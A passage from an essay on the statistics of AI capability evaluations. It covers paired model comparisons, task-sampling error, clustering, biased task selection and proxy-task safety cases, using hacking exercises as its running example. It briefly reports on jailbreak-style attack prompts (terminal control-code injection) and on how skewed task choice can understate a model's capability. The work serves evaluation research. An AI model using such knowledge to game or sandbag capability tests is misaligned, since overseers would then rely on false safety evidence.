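A company can also argue that a new model needs no extra safeguards because it is no more capable than one already in use. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the same safeguards as Claude Opus 4.6 because Sonnet had "lower or equal scores" on most of the automated evaluations.

The natural test compares the models task by task. Write p_i for the deployed model's success probability on task i, q_i for the new model's, and d_i for the difference q_i − p_i. With n tasks and m attempts by each model at each task,

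variance of the difference in scores = Var(d)/n + (W_old + W_new)/(nm).

For a claim about the tested tasks, the first term disappears, as it did for a single model. For a population claim it stays, but it is usually smaller than the two models' separate variances would suggest, because

Var(d) = B_old + B_new − 2 Cov(p, q).

The covariance is positive when the models tend to find the same tasks hard. As Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, put it in their own model of scores, difficulty that all models share cancels in any margin between two of them. What remains comes from tasks that suit one model more than the other. If the two models vary equally across tasks, the saving equals the correlation between their success probabilities, so a correlation of 0.5 removes half of the variance due to tasks. (Miller's worked example puts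 the saving at a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

Suppose the deployed model is the one that solves two of the 20 exercises half the time, for a score of 5%. A new model also scores 5%, by solving either the same two exercises or two different ones half the time. The table gives the standard error of the difference between the two scores, in percentage points.

| The new model half-solves | These 20 exercises | All such exercises, ignoring the pairing | All such exercises, paired |
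|---|---|---|---|
| The same two exercises | 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Two other exercises | 0.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the models share all the variation between tasks, so it cancels. The 0.7 is optimistic for exercises in general, because the formula assumes that the models agree on all exercises because they agree on these 20. In the second row, none of the variation cancels. The new model is no better on average, but it can break into two systems that the deployed model couldn't, and an evaluator would want to know that however large the error bar is.

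Equal scores don't show that the new model is no better. A small enough test would find no significant difference between almost any two models. The evaluator needs to fix a margin beforehand and check that the upper limit on the new model's advantage is below it. Here the 95% upper limit is about 1.2 points for the 20 exercises in both cases. For exercises in general, it is about 8 points if the two models solve different exercises.

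How much remains in practice depends on the models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared two training runs from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the standard error from randomness in the answers. On MATH-500, it was typically less than half, even between different finished models. These ratios are for one answer per question. Fifty attempts per task would cut the standard error from randomness about sevenfold, and the error from the choice of questions would then be the larger of the two, even in the SWE-bench Verified comparison. Disagreement between rival models can be substantial, as it was between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on *CWE-bench*.

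When margins are small, it matters a great deal whether a claim covers only the tested tasks or all relevant tasks. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model beat the next on a public leaderboard. When they treated the test items as a sample, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support. Many of those leads may be real on the listed items but give no evidence of a lead on others.

European rules give these comparisons some legal weight. The EU's code for general-purpose AI eases a publication duty for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on a personal wiki, describes the test for "similarly safe" as comparable benchmark performance and similarity in other respects, such as architecture. The second condition seems sensible because closely related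 models are more likely to have difficulty with the same tasks, and benchmark scores alone can't show that two models do.

Repeated comparisons can miss gradual changes that together cross an important threshold. Anthropic warns of this "frog-boiling effect" in one of its biology tests. If each release may exceed the last by up to 1.2 points, a model's score could rise from 5% to 11% over five releases without any release failing the check. Comparing every release with the same early model would prevent this. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired test to comparisons among several models at once.

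### What readers take from the score

The main objection to claims about the tested tasks only is that readers take them as general claims. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* accepts such claims only where the specific questions are the goal, as in a driving theory test with published questions or an attempt on a famous open problem such as P versus NP. It argues that on most evaluations people care about the underlying ability. That is surely true of hacking exercises, where the concern extends beyond the 20 practice systems. Anthropic also drew a general conclusion when it inferred from test scores that Sonnet 4.6 would probably give weapons programmes no more help than Opus 4.6.

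The reply is that evaluators should state this limit in the claim itself. NIST likewise asks evaluators to define explicitly which accuracy they are reporting. For the model that scored 3%, a well-worded sentence would be: "With the tools and time limits described, the model succeeded in 3.0% of 1,000 attempts on these 20 exercises (standard error 0.4 points, for these exercises only), and it failed all 50 attempts on each of 18 exercises." A misleading one would be: "The model's success rate at hacking is 3.0%, with a standard error of 0.4 points." The second sentence uses the same two numbers but applies the standard error for these 20 exercises to hacking in general, where it would be at least 2.4 points.

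Limiting a claim to the tested tasks helps the evaluator avoid overclaiming, but a safety argument still has to connect results on the exercises to real attacks, and someone must defend that step separately. Even a claim about the exercises themselves can go too far. Saying that a model "cannot solve" a task because it failed all 50 attempts is an overstatement, since it may still have a small chance of success. For that reason, Ye reports only a lower bound on the share of problems that a model could ever solve.

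## The case for treating the tasks as a sample from a wider population

The evaluator tests a model on 20 practice systems to learn how it would do against the real systems of hospitals and power companies, which the practice systems only partly resemble. A colleague with the same instructions would have built 20 different exercises and got a different score. Those who prefer population claims therefore want the margin of error to account for which exercises happened to end up in the test.

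Three evaluators each build their own 20 hacking exercises to test the same model as before, which solves one exercise in ten half the time and never solves the rest. Ann's set happens to contain two solvable exercises, so she gets about 5%. Bob's contains four, so he gets about 10%, and Carla's contains none, so she gets 0%. If each reports a standard error for the tested exercises only, rerunning the same exercises will give scores consistent with all three results. But the scores contradict each other as estimates of how well the model hacks, and a reader who saw only one of them would have no warning. Only the wider standard error of about 3.4 points, which also accounts for the choice of exercises, matches the size of the disagreement.

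Yarkoni argues in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* that a claim in words and the statistic behind it must refer to roughly "the same set of hypothetical observations", and that most statistical tests in psychology don't meet this condition. A safety report that calls a model poor at hacking also fails to meet it if the supporting error bar applies only to the 20 exercises tested.

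### Nouns, verbs and the luck of the word list

Coleman raised this argument in 1964 in psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people process language, and Clark made it famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers would test some people on some words and account for chance in which people they had tested, but treat the words as if the language had no others. An article in the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing* quotes Clark as estimating that "almost everyone" in language research made this mistake.

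In an invented example, a psychologist wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs. Thirty readers each see the same five nouns and five verbs and press a button when they recognise one. Nouns and verbs in fact both take 600 milliseconds on average, but times vary between words, with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, because some words are shorter or more common than others. The averages for five nouns and five verbs will therefore typically differ by about 25 milliseconds. If the nouns on the list happen to be faster by that much, people do recognise *these* nouns faster than *these* verbs, and thirty new readers would probably show the same difference. A new list of words would be as likely to favour verbs as nouns.

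If individual response times vary randomly by about 100 milliseconds, a test that accounts only for random variation among readers will find a "significant" difference between nouns and verbs in about 40% of such experiments, instead of the intended 5%. With 120 readers, the figure rises to about 66%, because more readers make the estimate of the accidental noun-verb gap in these ten words more precise. In AI testing, the readers correspond to attempts and the words to tasks.

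Psycholinguists had two standard tests. Each produces an F statistic, which compares the size of an effect with the noise around it. The test called F1 treats the readers as the sample, and F2 treats the words as the sample. Clark wanted a single test that allowed for both, and its simplest version, called minF′, combines the two statistics. Schuurman (2011) gives the formula in a set of seminar slides:

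minF′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2).

If F1 and F2 are both 5, minF′ is 2.5. With a few dozen readers and words, an F of about 4 is enough for significance, so the effect is significant in both separate tests but not in the combined one. Schuurman also gives a real example, an experiment on whether reading a sentence changes how grammatical people later find the same sentence or one with a similar structure. It compared 12 exact repeats with 12 sentences that shared only a similar structure. The effect of repetition type was significant by F1 and marginal by F2, but minF′ gave a p-value of 0.195, which is far from significant.

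Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no true effect and counted how often each test found one. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%. Requiring both tests to be significant, which became the usual practice, did not keep the false positive rate down to the intended level either.

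Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, argue that words must count as a sample for the same reason participants do, which is that researchers want conclusions about more than the ones they tested. The participants are mostly whoever was available near the university, but researchers want to learn about language users everywhere. Since nobody could list every possible sentence, most materials "must be a sample, rather than an exhaustive list". Much the same is true of the systems an attacker might face.

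Baayen and colleagues replace the F tests with a single regression that estimates the variation among readers and among words together. NIST's mixed model for benchmarks is the same kind of model, with AI models in place of readers. Baayen and colleagues say that the data can show whether the regression needs a term for words. That is right insofar as the data can show whether the words on the list differ, but the researcher still has to decide whether the conclusion is meant to hold for other words, as Abadie and colleagues later argued about clusters in general.

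### What the critics of Clark concede

Wike and Church objected in 1976 that experimenters seldom draw their words at random from the language, and that Clark's test, minF′, makes real effects too hard to detect. The field's main journal printed a ten-page *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976). Forster and Dickinson's simulations support the second objection. When words differ little from one another, minF′ is very conservative, so it finds effects less often than it should. Forster and Dickinson suggested first estimating the variation between words, then using that estimate to choose the test.

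Neither objection justifies a claim about words in general, though. If the words are not a random sample, the researcher has one less reason to generalise. If the test is too weak, the remedy is more words. The researcher can still make a claim about the words in the experiment, which Clark had not disputed. An over-conservative test makes psychologists miss real effects, whereas in an AI safety argument that a model lacks a capability, it stops a developer from showing that a harmless model is harmless. That is a real problem, but it is less dangerous than concluding that a harmful model is harmless.

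The more damaging reply came from Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. They agreed with Clark's analysis but said that his followers had misunderstood it. They argued that the rule of requiring both F1 and F2 was unfounded, and that F1 alone was correct in many experiments because the design already controlled for differences between words. One way to do this is matching, where the psychologist pairs each noun with a verb of the same length and frequency so that the two lists are about equally hard. Another is counterbalancing, where every word appears in both conditions. In a study of whether a related word speeds up recognition, half the readers see "nurse" after "doctor" and the other half see it after "table". If "nurse" is an easy word, it is equally easy in both conditions, so it doesn't bias the comparison.

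Matching cancels differences in the difficulty of the words, but the effect itself may still vary between items. If "doctor" speeds up "nurse" but most other related pairs show no effect, the average still depends on which pairs are on the list. Raaijmakers discusses this case in *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003). Matching also narrows the pool of words, since a noun with no matching verb never gets into the experiment. The exception is also easy to abuse. *On the use of multilevel modeling* (2007) points to published studies that reported both tests but drew their conclusions mainly from a significant F1, ignoring a nonsignificant F2.

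In AI evaluation, comparing two models on the same exercises is a counterbalanced design, so a developer who argues that a new model is no better than a deployed one can partly rely on this exception. But a claim that a model cannot hack rests on a single score, with no second condition to cancel out the difficulty of the exercises. The reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues does not cover that claim, so Clark's argument applies to it in full.

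### Miller's super-population

Miller applied this reasoning to language-model evaluations in 2024, and current practice largely starts with that work. Imagining a super-population of questions lets an analyst estimate the skill that a test is meant to measure. At the time, developers commonly printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was more than noise. The technical report on the Llama 3 models included confidence intervals, but Miller thought the intervals for reading-comprehension tests were likely too narrow because they treated related questions as independent.

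The framework splits the variance of the score into the same B and W as the earlier algebra. B comes from the choice of questions, and W comes from randomness in the answers. Answering each question K times divides W by K but leaves B unchanged.

Miller's worked example assumes that difficulty is spread evenly, so that p_i is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then B is 1/12. W, the average of p_i − p_i², is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one answer per question, the two add up to 1/4. With K answers, the variance falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its original value:

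| Answers per question | Variance removed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 5/9 |
| 50 | 0.65 |
| No limit | 2/3 |

Removing two-thirds of the variance makes the error bar about 42% narrower, and most of that gain comes from the first few answers. Repetition can remove at most a share 1 − ρ of the variance, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. Here ρ is 1/3, so the limit is two-thirds. In the hacking example, ρ was 0.47, so the limit was 53%.

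If a model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single token, the evaluator can get all of this reduction at once by reading off the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which removes W. That won't work for a hacking exercise, which takes a long series of commands. Miller warns against trying to reduce W by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. Suppose the success probabilities on a set of true-or-false questions are evenly spread between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives whichever answer it had favoured, so each p_i becomes 0 or 1. W falls from 1/6 to 0, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for one answer per question is the same as before, but rerunning the questions can no longer reduce it. An evaluator who saw identical results on every rerun could easily mistake them for a precise measurement.

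Different questions can also share material, and Miller adapted clustered standard errors from the social sciences to account for these groups. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions on each passage, and MGSM has the same maths problems in ten languages. The standard errors come from real Anthropic models and are in points on each test's scale.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error ignoring groups | Clustered standard error |
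|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, the clustered error is about three times the naive one, so the design effect is about nine. The 9,622 questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, which is not far above the number of passages. On RACE-H, the adjustment hardly matters, because each passage has only three or four questions and the model's results on them are only weakly related. The design-effect formula implies an ICC of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. Clustering should matter more for fifty attempts at one hacking exercise than for 16 questions on one passage, because the attempts are more alike, differing only by chance, and there are three times as many of them.

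### What repetition bought on a code benchmark

Miller's evenly spread difficulties were a teaching example. Zhou and colleagues measured the same limit in 2026, using the 16 models and 99 programming problems described earlier. They express it as a *variance ceiling*, the largest factor by which repeated runs can shrink the variance, which equals 1 + W/B, or 1/ρ. The ceiling is 3 in Miller's example. On the real problems it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34, so even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. The median ICC was 0.74.

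Zhou and colleagues ranked the models and compared each with its neighbour in the ranking. They resampled whole problems, which treats the problems as a sample from a wider population. For 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs, including all of the top three, the difference was too small to tell at the 95% level which model was better.

They also worked out how many runs per problem are worth paying for. If a new problem costs c_p and a run costs c_g, the number that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

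R* = √((W/B) × (c_p/c_g)).

On their benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem would be the best choice if a problem cost about 88 times as much. In the hacking example, W/B is about 1.1, so 50 attempts per exercise would be ideal only if building an exercise cost as much as 2,250 attempts. That may be realistic for a simulated company network that took a team weeks to build, but it is hard to believe for an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise. The exact number of runs per problem isn't critical, however. If problems cost a tenth of what the planner had assumed, five runs per problem would make the interval only 9% wider than with the best design.

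These results come from one set of problems at a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than many coding evaluations use. Higher temperatures, or more problems of middling difficulty, would lower the ICC and make repetition more useful. A hacking attempt also involves many more steps than a short program, so luck can affect the result at more points. The table therefore covers a wide range of ICC values. It shows how many independent attempts the evaluator's data would be worth for a population claim, with 20 exercises and either 50 or 5 attempts at each.

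| ICC | Where the value comes from | Design effect, 50 attempts each | Effective sample size, 1,000 attempts | Effective sample size, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Invented, for comparison | 5.9 | 169 | 71 |
| 0.30 | Lowest in Mustahsan and colleagues | 15.7 | 64 | 45 |
| 0.59 | Lowest in Zhou and colleagues | 29.9 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.74 | Median in Zhou and colleagues | 37.3 | 27 | 25 |
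| 0.95 | Highest in Zhou and colleagues | 47.6 | 21 | 21 |

Across the range that Zhou and colleagues observed, the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to between 21 and 33 independent ones, and the last 900 add almost nothing. An error bar that treated all 1,000 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of five to seven. If the evaluator had instead run five attempts on each of 200 exercises, the effective sample size would be about 300 even at an ICC of 0.59. Repetition helps more when the ICC is low, as it would be for a model with a small, similar chance of success on every exercise. In the row for 0.10, 50 attempts per exercise give more than twice the effective sample size that five do.

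### Different prompts that are nearly the same task

Even the figure of 20 exercises may be too high, because exercises that look separate can test the same weakness. Qiu handled this by grouping problems by their known sources, such as the template behind each maths problem, but often nobody has recorded the sources. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, try to recover the groups from the wording alone. A language model converts each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and an algorithm groups prompts whose lists are close. The number of groups is unknown, so a Bayesian model weights each possible number of groups by how well it explains the results. Every prompt within a group gets the same success probability.

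All 15 sets of prompts they examined were clustered, scoring above 0.6 on a measure that is about 0.5 for randomly scattered prompts and approaches 1 for tightly bunched ones. They then tested the full method on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The grouped model also predicted results on held-out prompts with 4–73% less error, which suggests that the groups are real. But the two models tested, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, are tiny by current standards, and stronger models' failures may depend less on a prompt's wording.

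The correction changes the scores as well as the intervals. One set of prompts is designed to make a model produce control codes that can interfere with a text terminal. By a simple average over prompts, the attacks succeeded 31% of the time against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. After the correction, the figures were 26% and 24%, and with groups labelled by people they were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. The scores change because Llewellyn and colleagues give every group equal weight, however many prompts it contains. If a benchmark has 40 versions of one trick and two of another, the simple average mostly measures the first trick. Equal weighting gives the average over tricks, which is a different estimand, so someone has to decide which of the two matters for safety.

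Some of the intervals became much narrower. For Mamba on the terminal attacks, the interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%. The statistical model estimates a success probability for each group it finds and averages them, so its uncertainty covers only those groups. It treats the groups as strata, in the sense used for the hacking exercises. This gives a better estimate for the kinds of attack in the benchmark, but it doesn't account for kinds the designers never thought of. A claim about the wider population must also include the variation between kinds of attack. In the example with four families of exercises, including the variation between families raised the standard error from 2.8 points to 5.1.

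## The objection that evaluation tasks are not a random sample

The standard error of 5.1 points for the four families of hacking exercises assumes that someone drew the families, and the exercises within them, at random, which nobody did. An evaluator might start with exercises that are free to download, leave out the ones a computer can't grade, drop three because their servers keep crashing, and replace two that last year's model had already solved. Each step is sensible but could change the score. The standard error measures only how much the score would vary between random draws, so it doesn't account for these steps. Sceptics therefore think the wider error bar has no better basis than the narrow one.

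Random selection of tasks is uncommon in AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 17.1% of the benchmarks used random selection from a defined set for at least some tasks, and 7.0% used only random selection. About 39% took some or all of their tasks from datasets that were easy to get. The review covers benchmarks in general, so the figures for dangerous-capability tests may differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability, acknowledges that its collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism.

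Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, made the general argument about research on crime and punishment. Their example is a survey of women living in one shelter for victims of domestic violence. A researcher can describe only those women, which is useful for planning their care. A researcher can also treat them as a random sample of all shelter residents in the area. That population is real, but the random draw is imaginary, because shelters differ in whom they admit and when. Finally, a researcher can treat the women as a sample of all the residents that the same social processes could have produced. This population is imaginary too, because it is defined only as the one the sample came from, and Berk and Freedman conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". Miller's unseen super-population of questions is of this last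 kind.

### Deming's two kinds of study

Even a random draw may not be enough, for a reason Deming (1975) explained in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*. He classified studies by what someone will do with the result. In an *enumerative* study, the action concerns the units on a list, as when a buyer assays samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. In an *analytic* study, the action concerns the process that will produce future cases, as when a farmer compares two varieties of wheat to decide which to plant in later years. The wheat already harvested matters only as evidence for that decision.

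Deming distinguished the two by asking what would happen if the investigator examined everything on the list. Assaying all the ore would determine its value, apart from measurement error, but harvesting every plot in the wheat trial would still not show which variety does better in other soils and weather.

A claim about a company's bank of 40 hacking exercises is enumerative, because after running all 40, the only uncertainty left would come from chance variation between attempts. A claim that attackers couldn't use the model to break into hospitals is analytic. Even testing every existing hacking exercise would leave further uncertainty, because next year's hospitals would run software not yet written and attackers would have new tools.

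Deming concluded that in an analytic study "it is impossible to compute the risk of making a wrong decision". A standard error can still be correct for the conditions of the test, but no statistical method extends it to other conditions. He quoted a letter in which a large airline promised nine new aircraft would have 1,250 hours of "thorough testing under all conditions" before entering service. No past test could cover all future conditions. After reading the letter, he resolved to make engineers specify in advance the range of stress that a test would cover, and explain that the results held only within that range.

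He still thought hand-picked samples could be useful. If doctors randomly assign two drugs to patients at one convenient clinic and find a large difference in outcomes, they have learned that the drugs differ, even if they never see such patients again. Similarly, a large gap between two AI models on the same hand-picked exercises shows that the models differ in some way that matters. A single verified success is also informative, however the exercise was chosen. But the objection does apply to a low score from one model on hand-picked exercises, because the score's value to a safety argument depends on how the model would do elsewhere.

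Deming also doubted that a random sample of everything would be the best design. A trial of two wheat varieties on plots drawn from all the world's farmland would give one average, and no farmer could tell from it which soils suited which variety. He preferred to pick widely different conditions on purpose, including extremes. Similarly, a model's average success at hacking all possible targets may be less useful than knowing which kinds of target the model can break into.

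### How the authors' expectations affect the tasks

Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* extended Clark's argument about word lists to tasks and research sites. Few psychologists model these as *random effects*, meaning as a sample from a larger set.

The published commentary *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability* accepts that the problem exists but questions whether random effects solve it, because the differences between items are often systematic. Modeling items as a random effect assumes that the choice of items is as likely to raise the result as to lower it, so that errors average out as more items are added. If the same person picks every item with the same habits and expectations, the errors tend to go in the same direction, and adding more items repeats them.

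Strickland and Suben (2012), in *Experimenter Philosophy*, tested whether expectations can affect a study in this way. They gave Yale undergraduates one of two opposing hypotheses about how ordinary people think about consciousness and asked them to write sentences for an experiment on it. Other people then rated how natural the sentences sounded. The two groups had written different sentences, and the ratings differed depending on which hypothesis the writers had been given. A standard error calculated from either group's sentences would not have reflected this difference.

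The size of the effect may not carry over from students writing sentences for a philosophy experiment to security engineers building test systems. But the direction of the pressure is clear enough, because a developer that hopes to release a model would like it to fail the tasks. The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues warns about incentives in choosing tasks.

A task author with no stake in the result can also choose unrepresentative tasks. Wells and Windschitl (1999) point out in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that examples which seem typical of a category may be unrepresentative of it. Someone comparing rock with classical music as a background for study might pick the Rolling Stones and Beethoven, but both are probably closer to the ideal of their category than to its average. A security specialist asked for a typical attack may likewise think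 of a famous one. The model has probably read a lot about famous attacks, so testing it on them could make its score too high.

### A suite that settles on the wrong number

Suppose there are 1,000 relevant hacking tasks. The model always solves 200 of them and never the other 800, so its true success rate is 20%. The test suite includes one in ten of the tasks the model fails but only one in twenty of those it solves, perhaps because evaluators discard exercises that older models found easy. The suite then has 80 tasks the model fails and 10 it solves, so the model scores 10 out of 90, or 11%.

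More generally, if the true share of solvable tasks is π and a solvable task is r times as likely to enter as an unsolvable one,

share of solvable tasks in the suite = rπ / (rπ + 1 − π).

This formula doesn't include the number of tasks. The table gives typical results for suites of three sizes, assuming a pool large enough to supply them. The 95% intervals treat the tasks as a random sample and use Wilson's method, which works well for low scores.

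| Tasks in the suite | Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 11% | 3% to 33% |
| 90 | 10 | 11% | 6% to 19% |
| 900 | 100 | 11% | 9% to 13% |

Only the smallest suite's interval contains the true 20%, and only because it is so wide. An evaluator who followed the last section's advice and spent the whole budget on more tasks would become increasingly confident in the wrong answer. More attempts per task wouldn't help either, since the model gets the same result on a task every time.

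The evaluator can't correct the score without knowing r. A score of 11% implies a true rate of 20% if solvable tasks were half as likely as unsolvable ones to enter the suite, 33% if they were a quarter as likely, and 56% if they were a tenth as likely. If they were twice as likely to enter, as they might be in a suite of famous attacks, the true rate would be 6%. The evaluator can't determine r from the results on the tested tasks, because r depends on the tasks that were left out.

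### When a clustered error bar sets a minimum

Defenders of the clustered error bar can accept all this and still argue that it gives a minimum. If a random draw leaves an uncertainty of 3.4 points, a worse procedure should leave at least that much. *Statistical Intervals*, a handbook for practitioners, takes a similar position. It requires users to check that their data can pass for a random sample, and cautions that without this assurance its methods might give "merely a lower bound on the total uncertainty".

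The algebra supports the reply in many cases. The average squared error of a score is its variance plus the square of its bias. In the suite of 90 tasks, the standard error is 3.3 points and the bias is 8.9 points, so the typical error is about 9.5 points. The standard error is far smaller than the typical error, but it is still a lower bound on it, because adding a squared bias can't reduce the total.

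This works only if the formula gives roughly the right variance for the way the tasks were chosen, and careful design can make the true variance much smaller. Suppose half of all relevant tasks involve web applications, which the model always breaks into, and half involve network services, which it never does. A designer who picks ten of each will always get the correct score, 50%. But the clustered formula treats the 20 tasks as independent draws and gives a supposed minimum standard error of about 11 points, when the actual error is zero. Designers who cover many kinds of attack are doing something similar, though they rarely know the right proportions.

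The minimum can also be too low to be useful. If an evaluator removes every task that the model can solve, the minimum is zero, as it is whenever a model fails every task it is given.

Dependence between tasks can have a similar but milder effect. Berk and Freedman simulated a probation officer who decides each case by recalling one of the previous four. If that earlier case led to a citation for breaking the rules, the chance of another is 50%, otherwise 10%. With 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 6.2. The correlation between one case and the next is only about 0.12, so a researcher would probably miss the problem. An engineer who adapts each new exercise from one of the last few would create the same kind of dependence, and grouping attempts by exercise wouldn't detect it.

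Where the minimum is valid, it is more useful for rejecting a claim than for supporting one. The model that scored 5% on 20 exercises had a standard error of 3.4 points for hacking exercises in general, so two standard errors above its score is about 12%. If a safety argument depends on the true rate being below 10%, the evidence is too weak even if the tasks were drawn at random. The score is low enough for an argument that only requires a rate below 15%, but the developer still has to show that the choice of tasks didn't understate the model's success rate.

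### What would justify a population claim

The most direct answer to the sceptics is to draw the tasks at random. That requires a *sampling frame*, which Deming defined as a collection of identifiable units, any of which the investigator may select. For hacking, the frame could be a list of all software flaws of certain kinds made public in a given year. It could also be a grid that combines types of attacker, target and method, with several written task descriptions in each cell. A program that generates tasks would work too, although the claim would then cover only tasks the program can produce.

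An evaluator who has a list of flaws can divide it into strata and draw at random from each. Suppose the list has 400 flaws in three strata, and the evaluator draws 20 from each stratum and builds a test system for each flaw drawn. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model either always or never exploits a given flaw.

| Type of flaw | On the list | Drawn | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 200 | 20 | 6 |
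| Network services | 120 | 20 | 2 |
| Memory handling | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The model exploits 8 of the 60 flaws, or 13%. But each web flaw in the sample represents ten on the list, while each network flaw represents six. The estimate for the whole list is therefore 60 + 12 + 0 = 72 flaws out of 400, or 18%, with a standard error of about 5 points. The tasks in this suite also had unequal chances of being included, but the evaluator set those chances and can correct for them, whereas nobody knew the chances in the suite that settled at 11%.

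Random selection protects against bias only if the evaluator keeps every task drawn. Suppose a simple random draw picks 60 flaws, but the evaluator can't build working systems for 15 of them. The model exploits 5 of the other 45, or 11%. The rate for all 60 would be 33% if the model could exploit all 15 missing flaws, and 8% if it could exploit none. An honest evaluator would report this range as well as the 11%. Replacing the 15 with flaws that are easier to build would hide the missing data.

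Strickland and Suben's result suggests another precaution, which is to keep task writers from seeing how models perform on their tasks. Someone will still have to drop broken tasks, so the rules for dropping them should be written down before the first run. The evaluator should also keep the rejected tasks, because running the model on those that still work is an easy way to learn whether the suite lost more solvable tasks than unsolvable ones.

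Finally, an evaluator can hold back fresh tasks and check whether the original score predicts the score on them. The fresh tasks have to come from a different process, because the same authors using the same methods would probably arrive at 11% again. The check also needs to be large. If an evaluator compares 90 tasks from the biased suite with 90 drawn fairly, the expected scores are 11% and 20%, but a standard significance test would detect the difference only about 38% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 260 tasks in each set. A check with 20 fresh tasks would detect only a much larger bias.

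Some of these practices already exist in ordinary benchmarking. *Measuring what Matters* describes an academic writing benchmark that drew its text samples from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify how they selected a benchmark's problems and to discuss what a non-random selection means for their conclusions. It also recommends holding back a subset of problems from new benchmarks, mainly to keep them out of training data. Even taking problems in order of recency, as Zhou and colleagues did, left no room to favour problems that the models would fail.

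Drawing flaws at random from an actual list would answer Berk and Freedman's objection, but only part of Deming's. The 18% describes flaws that are already public, and attackers will also use flaws that nobody has found yet. Deming described a railway that hauled iron ore pellets, where two years of tests showed little connection between the length of a train and the average load per car. Statistical theory gave no way to predict whether that would continue. The railway used the result anyway, because its engineers and accountants were confident that the next year would be much the same. Security specialists would have to make the same kind of judgement about next year's flaws, even though software and attackers change much faster than ore trains.

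## The argument that failure on easier or necessary tasks is enough

Someone who can't swim 50 metres can't swim the English Channel, so there is no need to test them on a random sample of longer swims. An evaluator could make the same kind of argument about hacking by showing that the model can't do something every attack requires, or something easier than any real attack. The conclusion would cover future security flaws and attack tools, which no sample of present-day tasks can represent. The only statistics needed would be a claim about the tested tasks and its narrow error bar.

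*Safety Cases* relies on this link when it asks for proxy tasks, such as answering basic questions about bioweapon development, that a model must be able to do before it can carry out a harmful strategy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more cautious, saying that failure on proxy tasks "provides evidence" that a model lacks the harmful capability. If failure on the proxy strictly implies failure at the attack, the proxy needn't be typical of real attacks, but if failure is only evidence, its strength depends on how closely the proxy resembles them.

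### The cyber template, step by step

The template by Goemans and colleagues leads from an overall objective to test results, and it uses both kinds of link. The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They set no numerical threshold for this risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate such thresholds reliably. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use well-understood techniques, and novel ones. No test covers novel attacks. Instead, the developer commits to watching for them after release, revising the safety case if any appear, and taking the model offline in an emergency.

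For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models and tests at least the easiest. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has a budget of up to $1,000 and uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The concern is that the model would raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. If the model can't help with such basic attacks, Goemans and colleagues consider it "unlikely" that there is another area of high concern. The AI Security Institute similarly says that a model incapable of the easiest risky actions is "very likely" to be incapable of harder ones, so neither treats the inference as certain.

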